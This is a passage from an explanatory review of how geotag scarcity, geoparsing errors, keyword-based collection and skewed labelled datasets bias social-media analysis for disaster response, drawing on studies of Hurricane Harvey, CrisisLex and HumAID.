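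Still, the change removed the geotags most useful to a rescue crew. About 24% of the geotagged tweets in Huang and Carley's data had coordinates, compared with 6% in August 2021. Coordinates from Twitter's own apps declined gradually, probably because some people kept using old versions. The number of place tags did not decline in the same way.

Li (2026) notes in *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* that posts with coordinates are also rare on most other platforms. Reviews on Google Maps and Yelp are an exception, because each is attached to a particular business or facility. Researchers can use them to study damage to shops or airports, but private homes have no review pages where residents could report flooding.

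### Why a city tag cannot support a neighborhood map

Most of the remaining geotags name a whole city. In Huang and Carley's data, 83.3% of place tags were for cities, 0.34% for neighborhoods and 0.51% for points of interest, such as stadiums or shops. Out of every 100,000 tweets, about 1,460 had a city tag and 15 had a tag for a neighborhood or point of interest.

Suppose 1,000 tweets about flooding are tagged "Houston". They could have come from any of the 84 neighborhoods that Fan and colleagues studied. If the mapping software places each tweet at the center of the city, responders will see a cluster of 1,000 reports downtown, even if downtown is dry. If it spreads the tweets in proportion to population, a neighborhood with 5% of the residents will get 50 tweets whether it flooded or not, so the map will show only where people live.

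City tags are still useful for coarser questions. Kruspe and colleagues expect them to be good enough to detect that a disaster has happened, and a national agency could use them to compare Houston with Beaumont. But they would be too coarse for Samuels's analysis of posting in 5 km² cells.

### Using the profile or the text instead

Far more users fill in a home town on their profile than use geotags, so researchers often use the profile to locate posts. Users can type anything there, including a joke. Even a real place may be where the user was born, works or used to live.

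Mandal and colleagues tested how well profile locations and places named in the text could stand in for geotags. For the 588,401 geotagged tweets in their Harvey collection, they checked whether each alternative matched the geotag at levels such as country, state and county. Profile locations matched fairly well for countries, less well for states and much worse for counties. Places named in the text matched even less well. The team warns that relying on profile locations at county level during the response could misdirect rescuers.

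When Mandal and colleagues calculated the share of each county's tweets that concerned the disaster, the location errors canceled out, and all three sources of location gave similar results. But the average sentiment of each county's tweets depended heavily on the source, because moving a few very emotional tweets between counties could change a county's score.

The test counts a location as correct only if it matches where the author was, but in a disaster responders often need to know where the emergency is. The test would mark the text of the tweet from Dallas about a house in Port Arthur as wrong, although the text is the only source that would send a boat to the right city. The low score for places named in the text therefore does not show that they are useless to a responder.

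The results may also overstate how useful profiles are for locating tweets. Mandal and colleagues could test only tweets with a geotag, and Huang and Carley found that people who give a location in their profile are more likely to use geotags. People who never use geotags post most tweets, and their profiles may give a location less often or less reliably.

### Which areas geotagged tweets come from

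Malik and colleagues asked whether the people who send geotagged tweets are spread across the US in the same way as the population. They collected 144,877,685 tweets with coordinates, sent by 2.6 million accounts from the 48 adjoining states and Washington, DC, between April and July 2013. They assigned each account to the census block group from which it tweeted most often, breaking ties at random. There are about 216,000 block groups, which are the smallest areas for which the Census Bureau publishes the kind of data the study used.

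If geotag users were a random sample of the population, plotting their number in each block group against its population on logarithmic scales would give a slope of 1. Malik and colleagues first tried this test on the number of men, and the slope was almost exactly 1, as expected. For geotag users it was 0.49, so a block group with twice the population had only about 1.4 times as many geotag users. Population explained 11% of the variation.

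The team then looked for other possible explanations for the differences, using a model that accounts for similarities between neighboring areas. The table shows what the published coefficients imply for two block groups that differ in only one respect.

| Difference between block groups | Difference in geotag users |
|---|---|
| Twice as many residents aged 18–29 | about 31% more |
| Twice as many residents aged 50–64 | about 12% fewer |
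| Twice as many Asian residents | about 8% more |
| Twice as many Black residents | about 3% more |
| Twice as many Hispanic residents | about 1% more |
| Twice as many rural residents | about 4% fewer |
| Median income $10,000 higher | about 1.7% more |

The paper's text misreads the coefficients and greatly overstates some of these effects. For example, it says a 1% larger population aged 18 to 29 predicts 39% more geotag users, but the correct figure is 0.39%.

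Age therefore matters much more than income in this model. The small rural effect is misleading on its own, because the model also adjusts for land area, age and other features that differ between city and countryside. Without such adjustments the gap is large. Hecht and Stephens (2014), cited by Malik and colleagues, found 5.3 times as many geotagged tweets per person in urban areas as in rural ones.

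Like the county comparisons, these results describe areas and may not hold for the individuals who tweet there. Visitors also affect the results. In 509 block groups, the method assigned more geotag users than there were residents, and the highest ratios were at airports.

Only 67 block groups had no geotagged tweets, and 30 of those had no residents. The most populous of the other 37 was inside San Quentin State Prison in California, where 4,854 people lived. But three months of tweets come from far more places than tweets sent during the few days of a flood, so this nearly complete coverage does not mean a responder would see a tweet from every area.

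### Which Twitter users add a geotag

Malik and colleagues compared geotag users with the whole population, so their results reflect both who uses Twitter and which Twitter users share their location. Sloan and Morgan (2015), in *Who Tweets with Their Location?*, examined location sharing separately by comparing Twitter users with one another. They collected a 1% sample of public tweets in April 2015 and estimated users' gender, age and social class from their names and profiles.

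Of 30 million users, 41.6% had turned on location services. Among the 23.8 million who had posted something other than a retweet, only 3.1% had a geotagged tweet in the sample. Huang and Carley put the figure at 24%, but they had an average of 2,065 tweets per user, so they were much more likely to find users who geotag only occasionally.

The demographic differences were mostly small. Sloan and Morgan found that 4.2% of men and 4.1% of women used geotags, and that users who geotagged were on average less than a year older than those who didn't. Among British users whose occupation they could identify, the rate ranged from 3.3% in routine jobs to 4.2% in semi-routine jobs and among small employers. The age comparison is weak evidence because they could estimate age for only 0.2% of users.

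Language made a much larger difference. Among people who used Twitter in Turkish, 8.8% used geotags, compared with 4.3% in Spanish, 3.4% in English, 0.9% in Arabic and 0.3% in Korean. A map of geotagged tweets from Houston would therefore not necessarily underrepresent Spanish speakers relative to English speakers. The effect could be severe in a disaster like the 2023 earthquake, which struck both Turkey and Syria. If equal numbers of Turkish and Arabic speakers tweeted, and the 2015 rates still applied, the map would include about ten times as many Turkish speakers as Arabic speakers.

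### Algorithms that guess where people are

Researchers can also infer where the other 97% or more of tweets came from. *The Effect of Population and “Structural” Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms* (Johnson, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) tested two published methods of doing this on urban and rural Americans.

The first method uses text. It learns from geotagged tweets where each word tends to appear, then combines the evidence from all the words in a new tweet with the user's time zone, language and profile location. The name of a local sports team, for example, makes some places more likely than others. The second method uses social ties. It considers the contacts with whom a user has exchanged mentions, and places the user at the median of their known locations.

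Johnson and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within 100 km of the true location. They trained each method on four mixes of data: the usual one, in which rural users are scarce; one that matched the urban and rural shares of the US population; one with only urban users; and one with only rural users. The table gives the share of predictions that were correct.

| Training data | Text method, urban | Text method, rural | Network method, urban | Network method, rural |
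|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 23.0% | 9.9% | 25.7% | 20.6% |
| Matched to population | 22.1% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 39.2% |
| Urban only | 27.6% | 4.9% | 27.0% | 5.0% |
| Rural only | 5.0% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 59.2% |

When trained on the usual mix of tweets, the text method located urban tweets correctly 2.3 times as often as rural ones. Matching the training data to the population barely helped. Even when trained only on rural tweets, the method correctly located 17.9% of them, compared with 23.0% of urban tweets when trained on the usual mix. A shortage of rural examples therefore explains only part of the gap.

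Johnson and colleagues attribute the rest to the method's design and how people write. Urban tweets contained about 25% more words tied to a particular place. Words that people use everywhere pull predictions toward cities, where most tweets come from. The method also assumes that a local word is informative over a fixed distance, but the name of a high school team is informative over a much larger area in the countryside, where school districts are bigger.

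The network method responded better to more rural data, although the percentages in the table don't show how rarely it produced an answer. With the usual mix, it gave a location for 13.1% of urban users and 8.1% of rural users. Multiplying these by the share of answers that were correct, it correctly located about 3.4% of all urban users and 1.7% of all rural users. With data matched to the population, the figures were about 2.6% and 3.7%, so it did better for rural users than for urban ones.

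A developer who looks only at overall accuracy has an incentive to make the rural results worse. The text method reached its highest overall accuracy, 21.0%, after the team removed a quarter of the rural training data, but its rural accuracy fell to 6.8%.

These methods are also far too coarse for a rescue. A tweet from Galveston that the software placed in Houston would count as correct. The methods may do worse for people who never use geotags. Huang and Carley found that such people tend to be connected to others like them, which leaves the network method with fewer known locations to work from.

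### Following a rescue message through geoparsing

Geoparsing can be much more precise if the author names a place. For example, someone stranded by Hurricane Harvey might have tweeted, "need a boat, 4 of us on the roof, elm st in spring by the kroger". Spring is a community north of Houston, and Kroger is a supermarket chain.

The software first has to recognize which words name places. According to *Enhancing spatial and textual analysis with EUPEG* (2020), early systems looked up words in a gazetteer, a database of place names and their coordinates, while later ones learned from labeled text. Either kind could misread the tweet. Without a capital letter, "spring" could be mistaken for the season, and a system may label "kroger" as a company. If it keeps only "elm st", the tweet could have come from any of the many American towns with an Elm Street.

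Next, the software has to choose among places that share a name. A common rule is to pick the one with the largest population or area. *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (2018) describes a news report that mentions Springfield, Waldo County Jail and Maine. The correct Springfield is a tiny town in Maine, but the population rule would choose the city in Missouri. A better system would use the word "Maine" to rule out the Missouri city.

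Finally, the software assigns coordinates. If it recognized only "spring", it puts the family at the center of a community with tens of thousands of residents. The street name narrows the search, and the supermarket narrows it further if the software can combine the two. Without a house number, a boat crew would still have to search for people on a roof.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Disaster Response with Social Media and GeoAI*, ran real Harvey tweets through a similar process. Their classifier, VictimFinder, caught 92% of the rescue requests, so 8% were lost before the address search. A second model extracted addresses from the text, and Google's mapping service converted them into coordinates, yielding 824 unique addresses where people had asked for rescue. Some rural communities had requests or damage reports on Twitter, although the official assessment listed no damage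 there. Geoparsed posts can therefore reveal places missing from other sources, though they also leave out many.

### Informal, misspelled and little-known names

Geoparsers do best on text unlike the invented tweet. *Are We There Yet?* (2020) reports that the best system it tested had precision, recall and F1 above 0.91 on well-edited articles about prominent places, using little more than the population rule to choose among possible locations. Misspellings, alternative names, missing capitals and short texts remained difficult. The paper also notes that most research had focused on large areas, and calls for more work on fine-grained locations.

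Rescuers need precise locations. "The corner of Lyons Ave & Gregg St" describes one point, but software that extracts the street names separately will return two whole streets instead of the point where they meet. Residents may also call an apartment block or a low-water crossing by a nickname that no gazetteer lists. The software can then recognize the nickname as a place but have no coordinates for it.

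HarveyNER, a dataset that researchers at Texas A&M University released in 2022, addresses the first part of this problem. Annotators marked the places named in tweets about Hurricane Harvey and sorted them into areas, points, roads and rivers. A model trained on this data can learn that a crossroads or a bayou is a location. But the examples come from one storm around Houston, so good results on them would be weak evidence that a model can recognize village names in Nepal.

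### Why geoparsing errors favor some regions

A geoparser's overall score can hide large differences between regions. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Geoparsing*, criticized earlier evaluations for focusing on overall performance and compared results by location instead. They concluded that published evaluations had been too optimistic, and that geoparsers need correcting for geographic bias before people rely on them for other tasks.

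*Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in humanitarian reports. It cites earlier work by Belliardo and colleagues, who found that existing systems over-represented places in richer and English-speaking regions. The causes included the training data and the gazetteers. If a gazetteer lists every suburb of a rich city but only the main towns of a poor province, a system using it cannot locate the province's other villages, however well it extracts place names from text.

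When a small town shares its name with a city, the population rule always assigns the town's posts to the city. Responders then see too little need in the town and too much in the city. Collecting more posts would not correct this error, because the rule would assign those to the city too.

### What large language models improve

Large language models can use the rest of a message to decide which place a name refers to. Cafferata and colleagues built a system in which one model finds the place names and another, acting as an agent, searches the GeoNames gazetteer repeatedly until it settles on a match. If a report mentions an earthquake in Argentina, for example, the agent can restrict its search to that country.

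The team tested the first step on 467 English-language humanitarian documents containing about 8,000 place names, and the second on 47 of those documents. The language models had substantially higher precision than earlier systems and smaller differences between regions. The gains were especially clear in regions where earlier systems had performed poorly.

This result may not hold for disaster posts, because aid agency reports are longer and better edited than tweets and give the model more context. The team also corrected the answer key using output from GPT-4o, one of the models it tested, and from a conventional system. Human annotators settled every disagreement, but a place that both the old annotations and the software had missed would have stayed missing. Cafferata and colleagues acknowledge that the agent also inherits the gaps in GeoNames.

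They also argue that missing a real place is worse than marking a wrong one if experts check the output, because an expert can delete a wrong pin in seconds but has no reason to look for a village that never appeared on the map.

Other recent projects address parts of the problem. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) uses language models to turn complex location descriptions into coordinates. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* looks for where the damage occurred, which matters when a post also names the author's home town or a shelter. *DisasterTD* (2026) combines text with images to choose among places that share a name.

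Images may also help when the text names no place. Li describes how models can infer a location from road signs, shop fronts, building styles or terrain in a photo. This works best when the photo shows something distinctive. A photo of brown water in an ordinary living room could come from almost anywhere, and one taken at night during a power cut may show nothing.

About a quarter of the HumAID requests for help that Molek and colleagues examined stated neither a place nor any of the other details they looked for. Even a better language model cannot extract an address that the post leaves out. If the system allows replies, it can send one requesting the address, or it can use the location in the person's profile and risk sending help to the wrong city.

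## What keyword searches leave out

Software can search for place names only in posts that researchers have collected. Because geotags are rare, most researchers collect disaster posts by keyword instead of by location, so their choice of keywords determines whose posts can reach a model.

### How a keyword list works

A team usually starts its keyword search with the disaster's name, the hashtags that news media and response agencies suggest, and combinations of a place and a hazard. *CrisisLex* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) gives several examples. For Hurricane Sandy in 2012, researchers used just four terms: "hurricane", "hurricane sandy", "frankenstorm" and "#sandy". For the 2013 floods in Alberta, Canada, they used 13, including "alberta flood" and "canada flooding".

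Twitter's live feed then returned any tweet that matched at least one term. A two-word term matched every tweet containing both words, in any order. "Alberta flood" would match "Flood warnings across southern Alberta", but not "flood in our basement again". Someone writing from Toronto has more reason to name the province than someone writing to neighbors in Calgary.

Teams could not add every useful word to a search. Twitter allowed at most 400 terms, and if they matched more than 1% of all tweets, it delivered only a random sample of the matches. A common word such as "water" could bring in irrelevant tweets and crowd out some of the relevant ones. Teams also could not limit a search to tweets that both contained "water" and came from Calgary.

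During the disaster, the team reads incoming posts, adds new hashtags and drops terms that return too many irrelevant results. A new term captures only posts published after the team adds it. If residents adopt a hashtag at midnight and the team notices it the next morning, the collection misses their overnight posts.

The places on a list also matter. *Finding Eyewitness Tweets During Crises* (Morstatter, Lubold and colleagues, 2014) gives a longer list for Sandy, with 33 different terms. The only places on it smaller than a city are the Hamptons and the North Fork, at the eastern end of Long Island. Staten Island and the Rockaways, two of the worst-hit parts of New York City, are missing. Tweets from their residents could still match general terms such as "power", but a hashtag for their own neighborhood would not have been enough for a match. In *CrisisLTLSum*, Rajaby Faghihi, Alhafni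 and colleagues (2022) matched tweets against a list of cities, towns and "famous neighborhoods", or used geotags and profiles instead. They acknowledge that their keywords were not comprehensive.

Some teams also exclude phrases that suggest another meaning. *Social Sensing of Floods in the UK*, a 2017 study, searched for "flood", "flooding" and "flooded" but excluded terms including "flooded with", "tears" and "migrant". These exclusions remove posts about being flooded with job offers, but they would also remove "kitchen flooded with sewage" and "the migrant hostel by the river is flooded".

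### Posts that match no keyword

Suppose a team covering a flood in Houston searches for "flood", "flooding", "flooded", "hurricane", "Harvey" and "rescue". The search would miss all five of these invented posts.

| Post | What it reports | How it avoids the listed words |
|---|---|---|
| "creek done come up in the house, we fixin to get on the roof" | A family is about to be stranded | Regional dialect |
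| "el agua ya llegó a la cama y mi mamá no puede caminar" | Water has reached the bed, and the writer's mother can't walk | Spanish |
| "dlo a ap monte nan kay la" | Water is rising in the house | Haitian Creole |
| "Brays is over the bridge by the church" | A bayou has covered a bridge | Local landmarks |
| "anyone on our street got a kayak? grandma's oxygen won't last till morning" | A medical emergency | Indirect request |

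Adding "water" to the list would not catch any of these posts. But a post about "a flood of emotions at the Harvey benefit concert" would match two of the original terms.

*On Identifying Disaster-Related Tweets* (To, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) quotes a tweet from the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California, that contained none of the study's keywords or hashtags: "Just a lot of shaking in SF but no damage!" Other people misspelled the hashtag as "#eathquake" or "#eartquake".

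### What keywords missed in six disasters

Olteanu and colleagues measured how many relevant tweets keyword searches missed in six disasters in the United States, Canada and Australia. For each disaster, they compared tweets that matched a keyword list with tweets that had coordinates inside the affected area, whatever their wording. Online workers labeled about 10,000 tweets per disaster, half from each sample. The team counted a tweet as relevant if it was directly or indirectly related to the disaster, then checked how many of the relevant tweets from the area matched the keywords.

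| Disaster | Keyword sample: share relevant | Location sample: share relevant | Relevant tweets in location sample that matched a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion in West, Texas | 98.0% | 6.7% | 29.0% |
| Alberta floods | 96.0% | 8.0% | 41.9% |
| Hurricane Sandy | 92.1% | 26.1% | 39.3% |
| Boston Marathon bombing | 86.3% | 15.9% | 25.3% |
| Queensland floods | 71.2% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| Oklahoma tornado | 66.2% | 9.0% | 45.4% |
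| Average | 85.0% | 12.4% | 33.1% |

Keyword samples look much better than they are when judged only by the tweets the search returned. For the Texas explosion, 98% of the returned tweets were relevant, but the search missed 71% of the relevant tweets from the area.

The relevant tweets included prayers and expressions of sympathy, and Olteanu and colleagues did not report recall for urgent requests separately, so keywords did not necessarily miss two-thirds of all calls for help. They found that keyword samples contained more tweets from news organizations and fewer from eyewitnesses than location samples. The difference was modest, with an average similarity of 0.984 between the two mixes of sources, where 1 means identical.

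*Semi-supervised Discovery of Informative Tweets During the Emerging Disasters* (Zhang and Vucetic, 2016) reused the roughly 47,000 labeled tweets from these six disasters that were still available. When their counts are pooled, 93% of the keyword tweets and 13% of the location tweets are relevant.

The location figure is close to the original, but the keyword figure is higher. Deleted tweets can't explain the difference, because Zhang and Vucetic had 4,051 relevant keyword tweets from Queensland, while the original percentages imply only about 3,580 before any deletions. The released labels probably differ from those behind the published table. Both versions show the same large contrast between collecting by keyword and collecting by location.

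### Why tests on keyword-collected posts hide the loss

In Zhang and Vucetic's data, 93% of the keyword tweets were relevant, compared with only 13% of the location tweets. A program could be right 93% of the time on the keyword sample just by labeling every tweet "relevant", so they discarded that sample and used only location tweets for training and testing. Finding the few relevant tweets among an area's ordinary posts is harder, and closer to what a responder needs in the first hours of a disaster.

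A test on keyword-collected posts can also hide unequal treatment. If a search matches 40% of the relevant English posts from a city and 10% of the Spanish ones, a model with 90% recall on the matched posts in both languages finds 36% of all the relevant English posts and 9% of the Spanish ones. Even a perfect model would find only 40% and 10%.

To and colleagues had a related problem when they compared keyword matching with a trained classifier on geotagged tweets from 11 US disasters. They had no human labels, so they treated the tweets that both methods selected as the correct answers. In the counties affected by the Napa earthquake, the keyword list selected 8,548 tweets and the classifier selected 116,187, with 3,948 in both sets. The team divided this overlap by each method's total to get scores of 46% for the list and 3.4% for the classifier. They called these scores recall, but the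 scores measure agreement between the two methods.

Under this rule, a tweet without a keyword could never count as correct. The classifier probably selected many irrelevant tweets, since it flagged about 40% of all tweets posted in those counties. But the test can't distinguish the classifier's mistakes from real reports that the keyword list missed. To and colleagues also compared the methods on tweets that people had labeled, and the list again did better. However, they had drawn its hashtags from the entire dataset, including the half they used for testing.

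### How common keyword collection is

In *Social media for managing disasters triggered by natural hazards*, Gopal, Prabha and colleagues (2026) reviewed 250 studies published between January 2010 and September 2023. About 70% collected posts by keyword. Only 182 used social media posts as data, so nearly all of those appear to have used keyword collection.

The review, published in *Natural Hazards and Earth System Sciences*, also describes biases in the research. About 95% of the studies relied on Twitter, and North America was the most common setting for case studies. Only 15 studies, or 6%, used posts in a regional language relevant to the place they examined. Most of the reviewed studies focused on response and recovery, with little work on early warning.

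Gopal and colleagues' search influenced some of these figures. They looked for "Twitter" in titles and reviewed only English-language publications, which may have left out research on posts in other languages. When they searched for "social media" and "natural hazard" instead, they found seven relevant papers, six of which their original search had missed, much as keyword collection misses relevant posts.

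Gopal and colleagues call reliability a major concern because posts can contain rumors, false reports or news of a different disaster. They recommend combining posts with outside data such as satellite images, rainfall records or official damage statistics, as researchers did in 65 of the studies, but warn that official datasets may not capture all of a disaster's effects. Outside data can help expose false reports, but it doesn't recover accurate posts that the keyword search missed.

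Exclusion terms pose a similar problem. Roughly one in eight studies used them, but only about 2% tested what they removed. Gopal and colleagues tried 56 terms relating to elections, music, emotions and markets on 1,000 tweets from India. The filter removed about 80% of the irrelevant tweets, but also about 20% of the relevant ones.

### Losses by language and community

Few studies have directly measured how many posts a keyword list misses in each language, dialect or neighborhood, so the effect on particular communities is mostly inferred.

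The *CrisisLex* comparison can't supply these figures. Before labeling, Olteanu and colleagues removed tweets with fewer than five words, which would include "water in house help", and tweets in which less than 66% of the words were in an English dictionary. The dictionary filter excluded most tweets in other languages and probably some with heavily abbreviated or dialect spellings. The labeling instructions also gave a tweet beginning "El tornado en Oklahoma" as an example to set aside. The average recall of 33% therefore applies to tweets of at least five words in fairly standard English.

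In Houston, keyword searches probably miss relevant posts in Spanish. In a survey after Hurricane Harvey by KFF, a health policy research organization, 42% of Hispanic respondents answered in Spanish. *How do people describe locations during a natural disaster* used a large Harvey collection whose search terms included "Hurricane Harvey", which does not match "huracán Harvey". But some people who prefer Spanish may tweet in English or add an English hashtag. To measure how much is missed, researchers would need to collect posts by location, have bilingual annotators label them, and compare the keyword list's recall in each language.

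Emery and colleagues used English and Spanish search terms to collect nearly five million tweets about Hurricane Maria. Twitter had tagged 39% of them as Spanish, so an English-only filter would have dropped nearly two million. The tweets came from a worldwide discussion, however, and the data don't show how many islanders' posts contained none of the search terms.

Language filters also make mistakes. In a set of Indian tweets that *MMT* (2023) examined, 11.45% mixed two languages. Twitter correctly identified about 95% of the English tweets, but it labeled most Hinglish tweets, which mix Hindi and English, as one or the other. A team that collected only tweets labeled as Hindi would miss the Hinglish tweets labeled as English. These tweets were not about disasters, so the rates during a flood could differ.

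For Haitian Creole, the best evidence comes from text messages that people sent to a free number, 4636, after the 2010 earthquake (Munro, 2010). These messages were collected without a keyword search. The volunteers who sorted them used their knowledge of local slang, abbreviations and spelling variants, any of which could cause a keyword search to miss a message. In a later paper, Munro used 40,000 of the messages to test ways of finding those that aid agencies could act on. Using patterns within words improved the results, according to Morstatter and colleagues, probably because different spellings of a word often share some of the same letters. This shows that spelling matters, but it doesn't measure how many Haitian posts a keyword search would miss.

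### Expanding a list from observed posts

One remedy is to let posts suggest new search terms. *CrisisLex* is a list of general crisis terms for this purpose, with about 380 entries according to Temnikova (2015). The most balanced versions that Olteanu and colleagues tested work as follows:

1. Take labeled tweets from past disasters and find words and word pairs that are more common in relevant tweets than in irrelevant ones.
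2. Search with the best of these terms during the first three hours of a new disaster.
3. Add the hashtags that appear most often in the results.
4. Combine the expanded list with keywords that experts have chosen for the new disaster.

Olteanu and colleagues built the general list from five disasters and tested it on location tweets from the sixth, repeating this for each disaster. The table shows what their average results imply for an area with 1,000 relevant geotagged tweets.

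| Search | Relevant tweets found | Irrelevant tweets collected |
|---|---|---|
| Expert keywords | about 330 | about 60 |
| Expanded list, narrow version | about 560 | about 360 |
| Expanded list, broad version | about 740 | about 1,000 |
| All geotagged tweets from the area | 1,000 | about 7,100 |

This is strong evidence that expansion can find posts the experts' keywords miss, because the test included tweets that matched neither list. But a term had to appear in at least 0.5% of the tweets to be considered. If a community wrote 0.3% of the tweets, a word that only its members used could not qualify, even if it appeared in every tweet they wrote.

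Other ways of expanding a list depend more heavily on its starting point. To and colleagues collected hashtags that contained a core word, then asked people to discard the irrelevant ones. Searching for "quake" finds "#3amearthquake" and the misspelled "#eathquake", but not "#staysafenapa". The method found up to 80% more relevant tweets, with larger gains in populous areas such as New York, where people used more varied hashtags. It could therefore widen the gap between big cities and small towns. *Emergency Vocabulary* describes searching a news archive with a seed list and taking the most typical terms from the results, which excludes any article that contains none of the seed words.

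Expanding the keyword list also tends to favor outsiders' words. Morstatter and colleagues found that people inside a disaster area used noticeably different words from people in other cities. Yet only 5,017 of their 200,974 Sandy tweets came from within 20 km of central Manhattan. A program that adds the most frequent words from such a collection will mostly add words that people elsewhere use to discuss the storm. Taking new terms from a location sample would reduce this problem, but only for communities whose members use geotags.

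### Multilingual lists and local advisers

To build a multilingual list, a team writes terms for the same needs in each language, then searches for all of them at once. *An introduction to the Europe Media Monitor family of applications* (2013) describes a news-monitoring system that does this in about 50 languages. Its developers gathered many of the terms from Wikipedia or colleagues who spoke the languages. *TriggerCit* (2022) describes a flood-alert system for Twitter that needs a high-quality dictionary for each language. Such a dictionary is harder to prepare for a language with few written resources.

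Translating an English list word for word would leave the same gaps in the new language. Emery and colleagues chose Spanish words by hand, including "agua" (water), "toldo" (tarp) and "luz" (literally "light", but also an everyday word for electricity), as well as the stem "inund", which matches several words about flooding. Their list would catch the Spanish post containing "agua" in the table of invented examples. They could use such common words because they applied them only to accounts connected with Puerto Rico. In a worldwide search, "agua" would return far too many posts.

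Local advisers can suggest words that no earlier search has returned. Before a storm season, a team could ask residents how they describe high water, what they call nearby creeks and bridges, and how they would ask a neighbor for help. It could try these words on past local posts, then ask the advisers to read new posts and revise the search list during the storm. The Haitian volunteers show how valuable local knowledge is for understanding messages, but their work did not measure how much it improves a search. Advisers also know some communities better than others. If a team recruits them all through an English-language city office, they may share many of that office's gaps in knowledge.

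### Semantic search

Semantic search compares the meanings of sentences instead of matching their words. A program called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. A search for "the river has flooded our home" could then find "Creek done come up in the house", although the two share few words.

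*Translating Under Pressure* (2026) uses this method to find crisis-related sentences for training English–Italian translation models. The system sorts 498 example sentences into five groups and calculates the center of each. It then gives every new sentence a score:

score(x) = the highest of cos(x, c₁), …, cos(x, c₅)

where x is the sentence's vector, c₁ to c₅ are the five centers, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The system keeps sentences that score above a threshold.

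The choice of examples affects which posts are retrieved, much as the choice of terms in a seed list does. If most of the examples are official warnings, a post requesting a kayak may be too far from every center to be retrieved. The encoder must also have learned the language or dialect of the post.

Zhang and Vucetic tested an earlier version of this idea by grouping words with similar uses, so that a classifier could learn from a rare word through the more common words in its group. When trained on only 20 labeled tweets, the best grouped version beat a classifier using individual words in five of the six disasters, but with 1,000 tweets, individual words worked better in all six. The advantage with 20 tweets may be somewhat overstated, because they picked the best of seven grouped versions for each comparison.

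Semantic search can rank only the posts that a team already has. If the team collected them by keyword, they would include none of the five invented posts. The team needs a random sample, a location sample or another source that doesn't depend on those keywords.

Another option is to collect tweets by person. *Intelligent Disaster Response via Social Media Analysis* (Nazer, Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes a method by Palen and Anderson that starts with a few broad keywords, then finds users in the results who have sent geotagged tweets from the affected area. It downloads up to 3,200 of each user's most recent tweets, whatever words they contain. This could recover the request for a kayak if its author had also tweeted about "Harvey" and used a geotag, but it would miss a neighbor who had done neither.

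## Which disasters, languages and judgements the labelled datasets contain

Annotators can label only a small sample of the posts researchers collect. Researchers train a model on one part of that sample and test it on another. If the sample has no posts in a certain language or about a certain need, the model has no such examples to learn from, and the test can't reveal the gap.

### The main collections

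| Collection | Labeled tweets | Disasters | Places | Languages | Collection method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrisisLexT26 | about 28,000 | 26, from 2012–2013 | Several countries, including the US and Italy | English and others | Keywords |
| CrisisMMD | 16,097 | 7, from 2017 | US, Caribbean, Mexico, Iran–Iraq border, Sri Lanka | English | Keywords, keeping only tweets with images |
| HumAID | 77,196 | 19, from 2016–2019 | The Americas, Europe, South Asia, New Zealand, southern Africa | English | Keywords, then a location filter |
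| CrisisBench | 166,098 | Many, from 2010–2017 | Those of its source datasets | 94% English | Merger of eight datasets |

*What to Expect When the Unexpected Happens* (Olteanu, Vieweg and Castillo, 2015) introduced CrisisLexT26. *CrisisMMD* (Alam, Ofli and Imran, 2018) contains tweets labeled together with their images. *HumAID* (Alam, Qazi and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger text collection, and *CrisisBench* (Alam, Sajjad and colleagues, 2021) is a merged benchmark that includes both CrisisLexT26 and CrisisMMD.

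The 26 events in CrisisLexT26 all generated significant activity on Twitter, according to iRevolutions (2015). A disaster in a place with few Twitter users was therefore less likely to be included. *Enhancing Trustworthiness and Minimising Bias Issues in Leveraging Social Media Data* (Abid, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) lists the dataset as free of geographical and language bias but describes no test that would support this.

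Collections in other languages are small. One Arabic corpus, covering four floods in Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia in 2018, has 4,037 labeled tweets, about a twentieth as many as HumAID.

### How much comes from the United States

The US share of tweets is between 34% and 84% in CrisisMMD and between 33% and 67% in HumAID, depending on how one counts hurricanes that hit both the US and the Caribbean. The lower figures count only Hurricane Harvey and the California wildfires in CrisisMMD, and only disasters on the US mainland in HumAID. The higher figures add Hurricanes Irma and Maria in both datasets, and Matthew and Dorian in HumAID.

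Six Atlantic hurricanes account for 54% of the tweets in HumAID, and five earthquakes account for 12%. Cyclone Idai, the dataset's only African disaster, accounts for 5%.

### How filtering shaped HumAID

Alam and colleagues started with 24.9 million tweets and removed those from outside the affected areas, which should favor eyewitnesses. About 98% of the tweets had no coordinates, so the filter used place tags or, when those were missing, profile locations.

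They then removed tweets in languages other than English because their budget was limited. For the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, this cut the local tweets from 172,067 to 19,988, a loss of 88%. A model trained on the remaining tweets learns about the earthquake from the minority who tweeted in English. The same filter removed no local tweets from Italy, Greece or Pakistan. People there surely tweeted in other languages too, so the initial collection had probably already excluded those tweets.

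Next, a classifier trained on older labeled tweets discarded any tweets it classified as irrelevant. It kept only 5,812 of 66,169 local English tweets about the Canadian wildfires. Many of the discarded tweets were probably irrelevant, but the classifier could also have removed a plea for help worded differently from those in the older datasets before any annotator saw it. HumAID can therefore have the same gaps as those datasets.

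### Merging datasets that overlap

To build CrisisBench, Alam and colleagues matched the different labels used in their sources by meaning, so "building damaged" in one source became "infrastructure and utilities damage". They left out tweets whose labels had no suitable match and, in one source, many tweets with several labels.

They also removed duplicates, because testing a model on tweets from its training data overstates its performance. They represented each tweet by its words and word pairs, and treated two tweets as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.75. This removed about a quarter of the tweets labeled for informativeness. The tweets about the 2013 Queensland floods alone included 2,270 exact duplicates.

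Five of the seven disasters in CrisisMMD, which is part of CrisisBench, also appear in HumAID. A model trained on CrisisBench and tested on HumAID is therefore tested partly on disasters from its training data, even after duplicates are removed.

### Testing on a familiar disaster

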